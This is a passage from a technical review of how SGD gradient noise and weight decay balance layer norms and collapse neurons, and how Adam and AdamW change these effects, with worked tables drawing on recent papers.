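Ziyin and colleagues instead write decay as a penalty γ(u² + w²) added to the loss. The gradient of this penalty is 2γ times each weight, so γ equals λ/2. In the text they say decay contributes γ per unit of training time, but their equation for a linear network has 4γ. The equation is correct for this penalty and agrees with 2ηλ per step.

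The ratio of the noise rate to the decay rate is ηC₀/(2λS). The table assumes C₀ = 1 and λ = 10⁻⁴. Its last two columns show how much of the starting imbalance would remain after 39,000 steps near a minimum if only one of the two effects were present.

| η | Batch size | Steps for noise to leave 37% | Steps for decay to leave 37% | Left by noise | Left by decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 256 | 25,600 | 50,000 | 22% | 46% |
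| 0.1 | 4,096 | 410,000 | 50,000 | 91% | 46% |
| 0.01 | 256 | 2.6 million | 500,000 | 98% | 92% |
| 0.01 | 4,096 | 41 million | 500,000 | 99.9% | 92% |

With η = 0.1, gradient noise balances layers about twice as fast as weight decay does at a batch size of 256, equally fast at 500, and about eight times slower at 4,096. Cutting the learning rate by a factor of ten slows decay tenfold but noise a hundredfold, so noise loses most of its influence late in a run, when the learning rate falls.

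The first row uses the same η, λ, batch size and number of steps as Kunin and colleagues' VGG-16 run with the weakest decay. If C₀ were 1 in that network, noise would have removed more of the imbalance than decay did.

Larger batches also mean fewer steps for the same amount of data. At a fixed learning rate, the total effect of noise over a run is therefore inversely proportional to the square of the batch size. Processing the VGG-16 data in batches of 4,096 would take only about 2,400 steps, and noise would remove 0.6% of the imbalance in that time. Raising η in proportion to the batch size, a common practice with SGD, would keep the total effects of both noise and decay the same.

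### The size of C₀

The value C₀ = 1 is arbitrary. Multiplying the loss by 10 multiplies C₀ by 100, but a developer would then divide η by 10, leaving η²C₀ unchanged. C₀ also depends on the data. For the loss (uwx − y)², with a standard normal input x and a label y equal to x plus standard normal noise, C₀ is 4 at the best fit. Doubling the standard deviation of the label noise raises it to 16. If a network fits every example exactly, C₀ is zero and balancing stops. *Loss Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes this case as irrelevant to large language models, because the available text far exceeds what the models could fit exactly.

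Researchers could estimate C₀ from gradients they already compute. The gradient for w is u times the gradient for the product, so C₀ is the variance of w's gradient across examples, divided by u². For whole layers, a rough substitute for C₀/S is the squared norm of one layer's batch gradient divided by the squared norm of the other layer's weights. If these squared norms were 1 and 1,000, and η were 0.1, noise would take about 100,000 steps to shrink the imbalance to 37% of its initial value.

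No one seems to have published a direct measurement of C₀ for a large network. The table therefore shows how the noise rate changes with the settings, but not how fast any real network balances.

### The law of balance

Real layers have many weights on each side. For any two sets of weights u and w with a rescaling symmetry, Ziyin and colleagues proved what they call the law of balance:

d/dt (‖u‖² − ‖w‖²) = −T (uᵀC₁u − wᵀC₂w).

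Here t is the number of steps multiplied by η, and T = η/S is the strength of the noise. For each training example, the matrix A contains the derivative of the loss with respect to every product of a weight in u and a weight in w. C₁ is the average of AᵀA over all examples minus ĀᵀĀ, where Ā is the average of A. C₂ is the average of AAᵀ minus ĀĀᵀ.

Both terms on the right measure gradient noise. w's gradient contains u as a factor, and uᵀC₁u is the total variance of that gradient across examples. Likewise, wᵀC₂w is the total variance of u's gradient. When u and w are single weights, C₁ and C₂ both reduce to C₀, and the law reduces to the two-weight result.

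The imbalance stops changing when the two variances are equal, a state known as noise equilibrium. In the two-weight network, this happens only when u² = w². With more weights, the variances can be equal even when the norms differ. Suppose each unit of squared norm in u produces 4 units of variance in w's gradient, while each unit of squared norm in w produces 1 unit of variance in u's gradient. The variances are then equal when ‖w‖² is four times ‖u‖², so if the two norms start equal, noise drives them apart.

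Unequal noise per unit of norm also explains why the two-layer ReLU network that Ziyin and colleagues trained reached equal noise but only roughly equal norms. The eigenvalues of C₁ and C₂ limit how unequal the norms can be. For example, if the eigenvalues all lie between 1 and 4, the ratio of the squared norms at equilibrium lies between 1/4 and 4.

Ziyin, Wang and colleagues extended the law to other continuous symmetries, including those of two matrices that affect the network only through their product. They proved that wherever the noise is nonzero, each family of equivalent weight settings has exactly one equilibrium, though it may be infinitely far away.

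Weight decay shifts the equilibrium toward equal norms. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, derived the compromise between the two effects. With λ as the decay strength, it is

‖u‖² − ‖w‖² = (η/2λ) × (mean squared gradient of u − mean squared gradient of w),

where the gradients are those of a batch. Strong decay makes the norms nearly equal even if the noise differs, and weak decay leaves the noise nearly equal even if the norms differ. Noise and decay can therefore work against each other, although in the two-weight network both shrink the imbalance.

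### A network that noise unbalances

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. *Broken scale symmetries in undercomplete linear autoencoders* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) studies a linear version, in which an encoder matrix compresses the input to fewer dimensions and a decoder matrix expands it again. The best such network keeps the directions in which the data vary most and loses the rest.

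At this optimum, the error lies entirely in the lost directions, which the decoder cannot reach. Changing the encoder cannot reduce that error on any batch, so the encoder's gradient is exactly zero. The decoder's gradient still fluctuates, so each step adds η² times the decoder's squared gradient to the imbalance and subtracts nothing. The decoder grows and the encoder shrinks, while the network's output stays the same.

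The growth stops only when the weights become so unequal that SGD is no longer stable. In this model, without weight decay, that happens when the squared norm of each decoder column reaches about 2 divided by the product of η and the largest variance in the data. Reaching this limit may take a very long time, because the team's formula implies that the squared norm eventually grows only with the square root of time. If the relevant variances are 1 and the batch size is 1, it takes about 20,000 steps at η = 0.1 but about 200 million at η = 0.01.

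Their early results suggest that ReLU autoencoders drift in the same direction. So gradient noise does not always make layers equal in size, even under plain SGD.

### Whether any amount of noise is enough

Ziyin and colleagues claim that even the weakest noise eventually separates SGD from noiseless descent, which is correct if training time is unlimited. In the two-weight network, any positive noise rate eventually removes the whole imbalance.

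With C₀ = 1, η = 0.01 and a batch size of 4,096, noise removes only 0.24% of the imbalance in 100,000 steps. SGD is then still almost as unbalanced as gradient descent without noise, although the two eventually reach completely different endpoints. Ziyin, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods stay close over a finite time when the noise is weak.

They also describe two regimes. When noise is strong, the weights reach equilibrium early and stay near it as the loss falls. When noise is weak, the network first reaches a minimum of the loss and only then drifts noticeably along the symmetry direction, so the loss curve can look flat long before the layers have balanced. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth estimate that their autoencoder returns to its best fit within roughly 1/η steps, while the imbalance changes over roughly S/η² steps. With η = 0.1 and S = 256, these are about 10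 steps and 25,600 steps.

Work on conservation laws treats the same slow drift as a small error. Marcotte and colleagues proved that, under suitable assumptions, SGD preserves the quantities that exact gradient descent conserves, up to an error proportional to η². *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) confirmed their conjecture that a layer with several attention heads has no independent conserved quantities beyond those already identified. It also proved that feed-forward layers with GELU or ungated SiLU activations have no conserved quantities, so noise has no conserved imbalance to remove there. Experiments with full-batch and SGD training supported the predicted laws. Noise equilibrium and approximate conservation are compatible, because a quantity that barely changes during one run can still vanish over a much longer one.

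### The entropic loss

The law of balance gives the speed of the drift, and a related method predicts where it leads. Gradient descent takes straight steps of finite length, whereas exact gradient descent follows a curve. To a good approximation, adding a small term to the loss makes the curve match the steps. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang average this term over batches and call the result the entropic loss:

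entropic loss = loss + (η/4) × (mean squared norm of the batch gradient).

At a minimum of the ordinary loss, the full-data gradient is zero and the extra term is proportional to η/S times the variance of the single-example gradients. Among weight settings that compute the same function, the entropic loss is therefore lowest where the gradient noise is smallest. In the two-weight network, the squared gradient norm is g²(u² + w²). If the product uw is fixed, this is smallest when u and w have equal size, which agrees with the law of balance.

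The same team found a sign of this effect in ResNet-18, an image classifier they trained on CIFAR-10. When they cut the learning rate after 100 passes through the data, the squared gradient norm rose. The entropic loss predicts a rise because a lower η weakens the penalty on large gradients. A second cut after 150 passes had little effect, which they attribute to the learning rate already being very small. This is evidence of a link between learning rate and gradient size in a real network, but it does not measure how fast the layers balanced.

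### Learning the identity

Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, tested the entropic loss on a task with a known answer. They trained the network

f(x) = (I + W₂)(I + W₁)x

to output its own input, where I is the identity matrix and W₁ and W₂ are 16 × 16 weight matrices. The labels were the inputs plus random noise, and every step used fresh examples. Setting both weight matrices to zero solves the task perfectly. So does any other pair for which I + W₂ is the inverse of I + W₁, and the ordinary loss is the same for all of them.

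The first experiment used label noise of equal strength in every direction, with η = 0.02, a batch size of 64 and no weight decay. After 2 million steps, I + W₁ was close to an orthogonal matrix in all 16 runs, so it rotated or reflected its input without stretching it. This is the balanced solution, because two matrices that are inverses of each other and have zero matrix imbalance cannot stretch any direction. The orthogonal matrix each run reached depended on its starting weights. The noise removed the stretching but did not lead the network to the simplest solution, W₁ = W₂ = 0. Adding weight decay with λ = 0.02 brought both matrices close to zero.

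When the label noise was stronger in some directions than others, the first layer stretched each direction by the fourth root of its noise variance. A direction with 16 times the noise variance was stretched twice as much, and the second layer undid the stretching. Weight decay reduced these differences, but in theory no finite amount of decay eliminates them. The predictions held across nine combinations of learning rate and batch size, with an average error in the first layer's stretching of 0.5% to 4.8%, compared with 58.5% for a prediction of zero weights.

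In a three-layer version, only the first and last layers showed the pattern of the noise. The middle layer stretched every direction equally.

These runs lasted much longer than balancing takes. For the runs with equal noise, the exact one-step formula implies that the imbalance shrinks by 0.04% per step near a solution, so it falls to 37% of its initial value in 2,500 steps, which we can call the balancing time. The runs lasted two million steps, or 800 balancing times. The 39,000-step VGG-16 run would last 1.5 of its balancing times, assuming C₀ = 1. The identity experiments are therefore good evidence that noise eventually balances the layers, but weak evidence that it does so within an ordinary training run.

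### Why factored weights collapsed

The team then replaced each weight matrix with a product of two matrices, W = AB, so the network could still represent the same functions. They started both versions from the same nonzero products, which already solved the task, and trained them for 800,000 steps without weight decay. The table shows the combined size of what the two layers added to their inputs, relative to the size of the network's input, averaged over six runs.

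| Network | Label noise | Direct weights | Factored weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Equal in all directions | 0.91 | 0.0016 |
| Linear | Unequal | 1.20 | 0.0016 |
| ReLU | Equal in all directions | 0.87 | 0.0028 |
| ReLU | Unequal | 0.80 | 0.0030 |

With direct weights, random label errors produce a gradient for W even when W is zero, so zero weights are no less noisy than the other orthogonal solutions when the label noise is equal in all directions. With factored weights, the gradient for A contains B as a factor and the gradient for B contains A. If both are zero, the gradients are zero on every example and there is no gradient noise. Arditi and colleagues proved that, in the linear network, setting both to zero is the only solution that minimizes the entropic term.

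Transformers also contain products of matrices, such as the value and output matrices of an attention head, but this task is unusual because the best function is the identity, so removing the added layers does not increase the loss. In a language model, a layer that reduces the loss receives a consistent gradient that opposes such a collapse.

Arditi and colleagues did not prove that SGD reaches the minimum of the entropic loss. Their method's predictions were less accurate in some two-dimensional tests where the directions in which the inputs varied most did not align with those of the label noise. The error persisted when they reduced the learning rate from 0.02 to 0.005 and extended training from 400,000 to 6.4 million steps. Their theory and experiments also leave out momentum, changing learning rates and adaptive optimizers such as Adam.

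### Balancing under Adam

Under SGD, noise balances the two-weight network because the smaller weight receives the larger gradient. Adam's rescaling removes this effect. The simplified Adam that uses only gradient signs keeps u − w constant as long as both weights stay positive. Gradient noise then makes the weights fluctuate together but does not bring them closer, so only weight decay can balance them.

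*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) proves that, in networks with many weights, exact training conserves the matrix imbalance if the optimizer gives every weight the same step size, but that the imbalance can drift if the step sizes differ. The more they differ, the faster it can drift. In experiments on recovering a low-rank matrix, Muon, an optimizer that rescales the update to each weight matrix as a whole, finished with far more imbalance than gradient descent. It still recovered the matrix almost exactly, so balance was not necessary for finding a low-rank solution.

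The batch-size formula does not apply to Adam either. Under SGD, a larger batch reduces the noise and slows balancing. But when noise dominates the gradient, Adam divides by the size of that noise, so each weight moves by roughly η per step whatever the batch size. The factor C₀/S therefore largely cancels out.

The entropic loss can describe optimizers with a fixed step size for each weight, and Ziyin, Xu and Chuang suggest viewing Adam this way. But Adam's step sizes change during training because they depend on recent gradients, and the theory does not yet provide a tested balancing rate for that case.

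AdamW may also produce equal norms for a reason unrelated to the law of balance. A weight whose gradient is pure noise settles near a size of √(η/(2λ)), however strong the noise is, so two matrices with the same number of such weights would have similar norms even if their gradient noise differed greatly. Equal norms in a language model trained with AdamW are therefore not, on their own, evidence of the noise equilibrium that SGD theory describes.

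## When neurons vanish or become identical

Unlike balancing, collapse can remove part of a network. SGD cannot leave a point where all of a neuron's weights are zero or where two neurons are identical, but this affects training only if it comes close to such a point. The loss gradient often keeps training away from these points, because it makes neurons that help fit the data grow. Chen and colleagues showed that gradient noise can sometimes overcome this effect, a process they call stochastic collapse.

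### How noise can bring a weight to zero

Suppose every training step multiplies a small weight by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, so the average over many such weights grows by 5% per step. But one increase and one decrease together multiply a weight by 0.9, so after 50 of each, it has shrunk to 0.5% of its starting size. The average after 100 steps is about 130 times the starting size only because a few weights had far more increases than decreases.

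Weights near an invariant set can collapse onto it because the gradient and the gradient noise are proportional to the distance from the set. In the two-weight network, for instance, the gradient for u contains w as a factor, so every step is small when both weights are small. Noise of constant size would not cause collapse because it would push weights away from zero as soon as they reached it.

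The continuous version of this process is geometric Brownian motion:

dθ = μθ dt + νθ dB.

Here μ is the rate at which the loss makes the weight θ grow, ν is the strength of the noise, and dB is a random change with mean zero and variance dt. The logarithm of θ shows what happens to a typical weight. A small relative change of +x adds about x − x²/2 to the logarithm, and a change of −x adds about −x − x²/2. The x terms cancel on average but the −x²/2 terms do not, so

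d(log θ) = (μ − ν²/2) dt + ν dB.

The weight falls toward zero if μ is less than ν²/2, even though the loss alone would make it grow.

Chen and colleagues simulated this with the loss (θ² − 1.5)²/4, which has minima near 1.22 and −1.22 and a local maximum at zero. The formula predicts collapse once the noise level ν exceeds about 1.73. The simulated weights stayed around the two minima at ν = 0.1, spread out toward zero at ν = 1, and collapsed to zero at ν = 2.5. In a sweep over 50 noise levels, with 10,000 simulated weights at each, the change was abrupt and occurred at about the predicted level.

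*Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (Ziyin, 2023) gives the condition for a weight to collapse to zero under SGD with finite steps: the average of log|1 − ηh| is negative, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature of the batch loss at zero. For example, suppose ηh is equally likely to be −0.5 or 0.4, so that each step multiplies the weight by 1.5 or 0.6. The average curvature is negative, so gradient descent on the full data would move the weight away from zero, but SGD still drives it to zero.

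### The signal needed to survive

Chen and colleagues worked out the condition for a network with one neuron, f(x) = w₂σ(w₁x), trained with random label noise of amplitude ζ. The neuron collapses if

σ′(0) × ηζ²/2 > |Σxᵢyᵢ| / Σxᵢ²,

where σ′(0) is the slope of the activation function at zero. The right-hand side is the size of the slope of the best straight line through the origin, which measures how much there is to learn. They simulated 1,000 such neurons on 32 points scattered around the line y = x. The share that collapsed rose abruptly near the predicted noise level. With σ′(0) = 1, collapse on these data requires ηζ² to exceed about 2, which is very strong noise.

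They also studied a two-layer linear network, the student, that learns from the noisy outputs of a fixed low-rank matrix, the teacher. Under simplifying assumptions, the student's learning splits into independent modes, one for each singular value s of the input-output data. The main assumptions are that the inputs are uncorrelated and that the gradient noise and the starting weights line up with the singular directions of the data. Without noise, the student's own singular value for each mode grows until it reaches s. With noise, the student loses the mode if

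s < ηζ²/2.

Below this threshold, the logarithm of a small student value falls at an average rate of ηζ² − 2s per unit of time, and one unit of time is 1/η steps. The time to shrink a hundredfold is therefore

ln(100) / (ηζ² − 2s).

With η = 0.1 and ζ = 1, the threshold is 0.05. A mode with no signal shrinks a hundredfold in about 460 steps, and a mode with s = 0.02 does so in about 770. Shrinking takes much longer close to the threshold, about 2,300 steps for s = 0.04 and 23,000 for s = 0.049. These times describe the average fall of the logarithm. For s = 0.02, the logarithm falls by 4.6 on average over 770 steps, with a standard deviation of about 5.5, so some runs lose the mode much sooner and others still have it by then.

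A ζ of 1 is also large for training with batches. In this model, ζ² corresponds to C₀/S, the variance of the slope on a batch. The table assumes C₀ = 1, as in the balancing calculations.

| η | Batch size | Signal below which a mode collapses | Steps for a mode with no signal to shrink a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 460 |
| 0.1 | 256 | 0.0002 | 118,000 |
| 0.01 | 256 | 0.00002 | 11.8 million |
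| 0.01 | 4,096 | 0.000001 | 189 million |

With ordinary batch sizes, noise removes only modes with extremely weak signals, and even those take a long time to disappear. Weight decay of strength λ reduces the growth rate of a weight's logarithm by λ, and noise reduces it by ηζ²/2, so noise acts like extra weight decay of strength ηζ²/2. This is 0.0002 in the second row of the table, similar to the decay used to train many image classifiers, and about one millionth in the last row.

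The threshold is proportional to the learning rate η, so lowering η allows some lost modes to return. Chen and colleagues trained students for 50,000 steps at a learning rate of 3, then for 10,000 steps at 0.3. The inputs and outputs had 64 dimensions, and the teacher had eight modes with signals between 0.5 and 1. After the drop, modes above the new threshold started to grow again, but the smaller a mode had become, the longer it took to recover. The 10,000 steps were too few for weak modes, which mostly reflected noise in the training data. Students trained with more label noise reached a lower test loss after the drop, as did students trained with smaller batches instead of label noise.

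### Noise in many directions

The threshold s < ηζ²/2 applies to modes that can move in only one direction. A neuron has many incoming and outgoing weights, and sideways noise increases its distance from zero, for the same reason that gradient noise lengthens a weight vector followed by normalization. If noise proportional to the distance acts equally in k directions, the logarithm of the distance changes at the average rate

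μ + (k − 2)ν²/2.

With k = 1 this is the earlier formula. With k = 2 the noise has no effect on the typical distance, and with more directions it moves the weights away from the invariant set. Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, also conclude that when equal noise acts in two or more directions, only the loss or weight decay can trap the weights.

Real batch noise is stronger in some directions than in others, which makes collapse easier. Chen and colleagues proved a general condition that is sufficient for collapse, but noise alone meets it only if more than half of the noise variance in directions leading away from the invariant set lies along the line between the weights and the set. This is a demanding requirement for a neuron with thousands of weights, though collapse may also occur in some cases that do not meet it.

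### Weight decay at a mirror

Weight decay does not have this problem because it shrinks the distance in every direction at once. Symmetry also makes weight decay more effective at removing neurons.

Suppose a model must learn a small number s. A model with a single weight p and the loss (p − s)²/2 + λp²/2 settles at p = s/(1 + λ), which is zero only if s is zero. A model that represents s as the product of two weights, uw, has the loss (uw − s)²/2 + λ(u² + w²)/2. For a given product, the decay term is smallest when u and w are equal, where it equals λ times the product. The minimum is therefore at uw = s − λ if s is larger than λ, and at zero otherwise. With s = 0.08 and λ = 0.1, the first model learns 0.073 and the second learns zero.

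The difference comes from the sign-flip symmetry. Flipping both signs leaves uw unchanged, so near zero the loss can depend only on squares and products of the weights. The decay term is also quadratic, so whichever term is stronger determines whether the weights vanish. In the single-weight model, the loss changes in proportion to p, which is larger than the p² decay term when p is small enough.

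Ziyin proved a general version for any mirror symmetry, meaning any reflection of the weights that leaves the loss unchanged. Moving the weights to the nearest point on the mirror always reduces their squared norm. So for any weights off the mirror, there is a finite decay strength above which that nearest point has the lower total loss. With strong enough decay, every minimum lies on the mirror.

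The theorem does not say that an ordinary λ is strong enough. In the two-weight model, λ has to exceed the signal. Adding the effect of noise gives the condition for a one-dimensional mode to vanish under SGD:

s < λ + ηζ²/2.

*Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization* (2024) likewise treats the two effects as separate mechanisms. It attributes collapse to noise when the ratio of learning rate to batch size is high.

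Ziyin showed how strong the effect of decay can be by replacing every weight in a ResNet-18 classifier with the product of two weights and training it for 200 passes through CIFAR-10 with λ = 0.0005. The trained network was very sparse, and setting all weights below one millionth to zero had no visible effect on its accuracy. Both it and the ordinary version reached about 93% test accuracy. But this network had a rescaling symmetry for every weight. Ordinary networks have at most one per neuron, so decay has to remove the whole neuron or none of it.

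Gated feed-forward layers are more vulnerable to decay under SGD because each channel multiplies its gate, up and down weights together. If all three have size ε, the channel's output is proportional to ε³ and its gradients to ε², while decay is proportional to ε. Once ε is small enough, decay outweighs the gradient for any positive λ. A channel that still has a useful signal can therefore disappear if its weights become small during training.

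Weight decay does less to make neurons identical than to make them vanish. Consider two ReLU neurons that respond to the same direction in the input and contribute 3 and 1 units to the same output. If each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are balanced, its squared norm is twice its contribution, so the total is 6 + 2 = 8. Two identical neurons contributing 2 units each have the same total, 4 + 4 = 8, so decay does not push the neurons toward either arrangement. Ziyin's theorem still holds for the mirror symmetry that swaps the two neurons, but averaging their weights changes the output, and λ has to be large enough to make up for that change.

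### Tests on image classifiers

Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in VGG-16, trained on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-100. Both datasets have 50,000 small training images, divided into 10 classes in CIFAR-10 and 100 in CIFAR-100. They replaced ReLU with GELU because ReLU has an additional symmetry that would complicate the search. They trained both networks using SGD with a momentum of 0.9 and a λ of 0.0005.

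They counted a neuron as vanished if its incoming and outgoing weights were both below 10% of the largest norm in the layer. Among the remaining neurons, they measured similarity with

distance = 2‖a − b‖² / (‖a‖² + ‖b‖²),

where a and b contain all the incoming and outgoing weights of two neurons. Two unrelated neurons have a distance of about 2, and identical ones have a distance of 0. They grouped neurons closer than 0.1 and counted each group as one independent neuron. They describe this cutoff as a difference of 10% of the norm, but their formula squares the difference, so 0.1 corresponds to about 32% of the norm, or a cosine similarity of 0.95. Even so, this is far closer than chance would bring neurons with thousands of weights.

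Several layers contained large clusters of near-identical neurons, both in VGG-16 after 100,000 steps at η = 0.1 and in ResNet-18 after 1 million steps at η = 0.02. Neurons that clustered by their incoming weights also had similar outgoing weights, as the symmetry argument requires. Other layers showed little collapse, and the distances stayed near 2. The share of independent neurons in VGG-16 fell sharply between the seventh and eighth convolutional layers, where the number of channels doubles from 256 to 512, which suggests the extra channels were not needed.

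Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons, as the theory predicts. Batch size had no clear effect, although larger batches should weaken the noise and reduce collapse. Chen and colleagues suggest that this may be because they sampled images without replacement and applied random transformations to them.

Weight decay could also explain the collapse. With the tenfold speed-up from momentum, K was about 50 for the VGG-16 run and 100 for the ResNet-18 run, compared with at most 5.6 for the documented language model runs. Raising the learning rate strengthens decay as well as noise, while changing the batch size at a fixed number of steps leaves K unchanged. The results for both settings are therefore what one would expect if decay caused much of the collapse.

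Noise may have been strong too, because momentum raises the effective learning rate tenfold, to 1 for VGG-16. If C₀ were 1 and the batch size 128, noise would act like a decay of about 0.004, eight times the actual λ. But C₀ is unknown, and it falls as a network learns to fit its training images. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues mislabeled a share of the images in each batch, and more label noise led to more collapse. This is better evidence for noise because the decay stayed the same, but it is not conclusive. Wrong labels also make the best predictions less confident, which allows decay to shrink the weights further.

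Ziyin separated the two effects more clearly by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without weight decay, for 100 passes with η = 0.1, a momentum of 0.9 and a batch size of 128. With λ = 0.001, the 128 neurons in the penultimate layer formed blocks whose activations on 2,000 test images were strongly correlated. Such blocks were rare without decay, so noise alone was apparently not enough to produce them at these settings. The test is indirect, however, because correlated neurons need not have identical weights. With only ten classes, two neurons that respond to the same class will be correlated even if they detect different features.

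### Dropping the learning rate later

Image classifiers often generalize better if training continues at a high learning rate after the loss has stopped improving. Chen and colleagues tested whether collapse explains this. They trained both networks at η = 0.1, where training loss and test accuracy levelled off by 10,000 steps, and lowered η to 0.01 after 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 steps. Averaged over eight runs, later drops led to higher final test accuracy, and networks with later drops had fewer independent neurons when η was lowered.

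This matches the behavior of the linear student, but it does not show that collapse improved the accuracy. A later drop also gives decay more time to act (K is 5, 10 or 20 by the time of the drop) and gives the network more time to learn better features. Testing the explanation would require preventing collapse, for example by replacing duplicated neurons with new ones, while keeping the rest of training the same.

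### Steps and passes through the data

At a batch size of 128, a common choice for CIFAR, one pass through the data takes 391 steps. Chen and colleagues do not list their default batch size in their published settings, so the next table uses this figure to estimate the number of passes in their runs. The ImageNet row describes a standard recipe with a batch size of 256.

| Run | Steps | Passes through the data |
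|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues | 100,000 | 256 |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, Chen and colleagues | 1,000,000 | 2,560 |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Ziyin | 39,100 | 100 |
| Typical ImageNet classifier | 450,000 | 90 |
| 610M language model of Bergsma and colleagues, 20 tokens per parameter | 23,400 | 1 or less |

How fast neurons collapse depends on the number of training steps, and the CIFAR runs are not unusually long by that measure, since a typical ImageNet run has more steps than the VGG-16 run. The number of passes over the data also matters. After hundreds of passes, a network can fit nearly all its training images, and many neurons then receive almost no gradient to counteract decay. A language model that sees each text about once still makes many errors at the end of training, so its neurons are more likely to keep receiving useful gradients.

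### Residual connections

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output. When it joins two layers, a neuron in the second still passes on a signal from the first even if its own incoming weights are zero. Chen and colleagues showed that the neuron therefore collapses only if its incoming and outgoing weights, and those of its counterpart in the earlier layer, are all zero. Two neurons merge only if their counterparts also merge. The share of independent neurons in ResNet-18 rose and fell from layer to layer, which Chen and colleagues attribute to this stricter condition.

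In a transformer, residual connections run through the entire model, so a coordinate of the main vector can vanish only if the token embeddings and every layer that reads or writes that coordinate lose it. The hidden neurons of a feed-forward layer don't have this extra protection. They lie inside a branch that the residual connection bypasses, so one can vanish without any change elsewhere.

Residual connections can also remove a symmetry. Ziyin trained a network that multiplies its input by two 200 × 200 matrices, using batches of one example and no weight decay. The product of the matrices lost rank when the gradient noise was strong. When Ziyin added the identity to each matrix, so that the network computed (I + W)(I + U)x, the product kept full rank at every noise level. With the identity added, multiplying W and U by opposite rotations changes the output, and zero weights no longer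 block the signal.

### Collapse under Adam and AdamW

The geometric Brownian motion argument that noise draws weights toward zero requires steps that shrink along with the weights. Adam's rescaled steps do not, so noise keeps the weights away from zero. This changes only when gradients are so small that Adam's stabilizing constant, typically 10⁻⁸, dominates the denominator of the step.

Noise could still make neurons identical under Adam, even though the corresponding argument for vanishing neurons does not hold. Two nearly identical neurons have almost the same gradients on every batch, and Adam divides those gradients by almost the same numbers, so the difference between the neurons' steps still shrinks as they approach each other.

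Ramachandran and Sra derived conditions under which Adam and AdamW trap such pairs. They measured these conditions in a small transformer trained with AdamW on modular arithmetic (addition and similar operations on remainders). The trapping condition held for pairs of feed-forward neurons at 50–62% of checkpoints, and the average movement was inward at 63–74%. In some periods, the measured separation shrank by a factor of more than 1,000. But sudden instabilities repeatedly interrupted the process, and the theory applies only over periods shorter than the time between two instabilities. The condition also includes the effects of the loss and weight decay, so these figures do not isolate the effect of noise. The researchers leave measurements in large-scale training to future work.

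In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on vanishing neurons in a language model. They trained models with 30 million parameters on 393 million tokens of simple children's stories and compared AdamW with L2 regularization, an older way of adding weight decay to Adam. L2 regularization adds the decay term λw to the gradient before Adam divides by the gradient's usual size, which magnifies the decay for neurons with small gradients. AdamW avoids this by applying decay separately.

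They counted a feed-forward neuron as nearly unused if the norm of its outgoing weights was less than a tenth of the average in its layer.

| Training method | Nearly unused neurons | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Adam with L2 | 23.9% | 1.378 |
| Adam with L2, decay scaled to each neuron's gradient | 1.3% | 1.367 |
| AdamW, λ = 0.1 | 0.9% | 1.330 |

With L2 regularization, about half of the neurons in the first two layers became nearly unused. Scaling each neuron's decay to the size of its gradient prevented almost all of this and slightly lowered the loss. Sager and colleagues conclude that a neuron stays in use if its gradient is large relative to the other parts of its update, such as L2 decay. The result for AdamW agrees with the earlier calculation that a small but consistent gradient is enough to preserve a weight. If the AdamW runs used the same learning rate schedule as the others,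 their K was about 2.4, enough to shrink an idle weight to 9% of its starting size.

Sager and colleagues also found that neurons can vanish without gradient noise. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on modular addition, using Adam with L2 regularization and all the training data at every step. About 84 neurons in the first hidden layer ended up nearly unused. The layer's outgoing weights were distributed almost evenly across its neurons when the network first fitted its training data, then became concentrated in fewer neurons during the long period before the network generalized to new examples.

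AdamW can lead to a similar concentration in extreme cases. In a transformer with 4,096 feed-forward neurons, trained on modular addition for 60,000 passes, the gradients became so small that Adam's stabilizing constant dominated the updates. The outgoing weights were then about as concentrated as if 61% of the neurons had equal weights and the rest had none. When the researchers exempted the normalization layers from weight decay, as many current recipes do, the constant no longer dominated and the figure rose to 82%.

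The 0.9% figure comes from a small model trained on simple text, and it does not include duplicated neurons. Apparently no one has published a count of near-identical neurons in a released large language model, or a repetition of the VGG-16 and ResNet-18 measurements on ImageNet. Researchers have counted dead neurons in language models, but a neuron that never activates can still have large weights, so those counts don't measure how many neurons have weights near zero. Counting duplicates would require only the released weights and a correction for the rescaling symmetry of each channel.

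## Whether gradient noise changes what is learned when data are seen once

Most of the evidence for collapse comes from networks trained on the same examples many times. Language model pretraining usually uses each piece of text about once, so there is no small, fixed set of examples to memorize. Gradient noise therefore can't help by preventing overfitting, but it could still lead training to a different solution.

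*Beyond Implicit Bias* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) provides the main evidence that gradient noise does not change what is learned when data are seen once. Its experiments support a "golden path" for single-pass training, in which small and large batches lead a network through nearly the same functions and noise only makes progress slower and less steady. For repeated data, they support a "fork in the road", in which small and large batches lead to different functions.

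### Fresh and repeated data

They compared batch sizes in three settings, each with plentiful data and with a small set that the network saw repeatedly.

| Network | Plentiful data | Repeated data | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-5m, 5 million synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10 | 50,000 of these images | SGD with momentum |
| ConvNext-T | ImageNet, 10 passes with random crops and flips | 128,000 ImageNet images | AdamW |
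| GPT-2-small, 124 million parameters | C4, a collection of web text | About 100 million tokens of C4 | Adam without weight decay |

The ImageNet runs only approximate single-pass training, since the network saw ten altered versions of each image.

With plentiful data, larger batches gave better results after the same number of steps in all three settings. When data were repeated, the runs at first matched those on fresh data, but then the large-batch runs leveled off and the small-batch runs overtook them.

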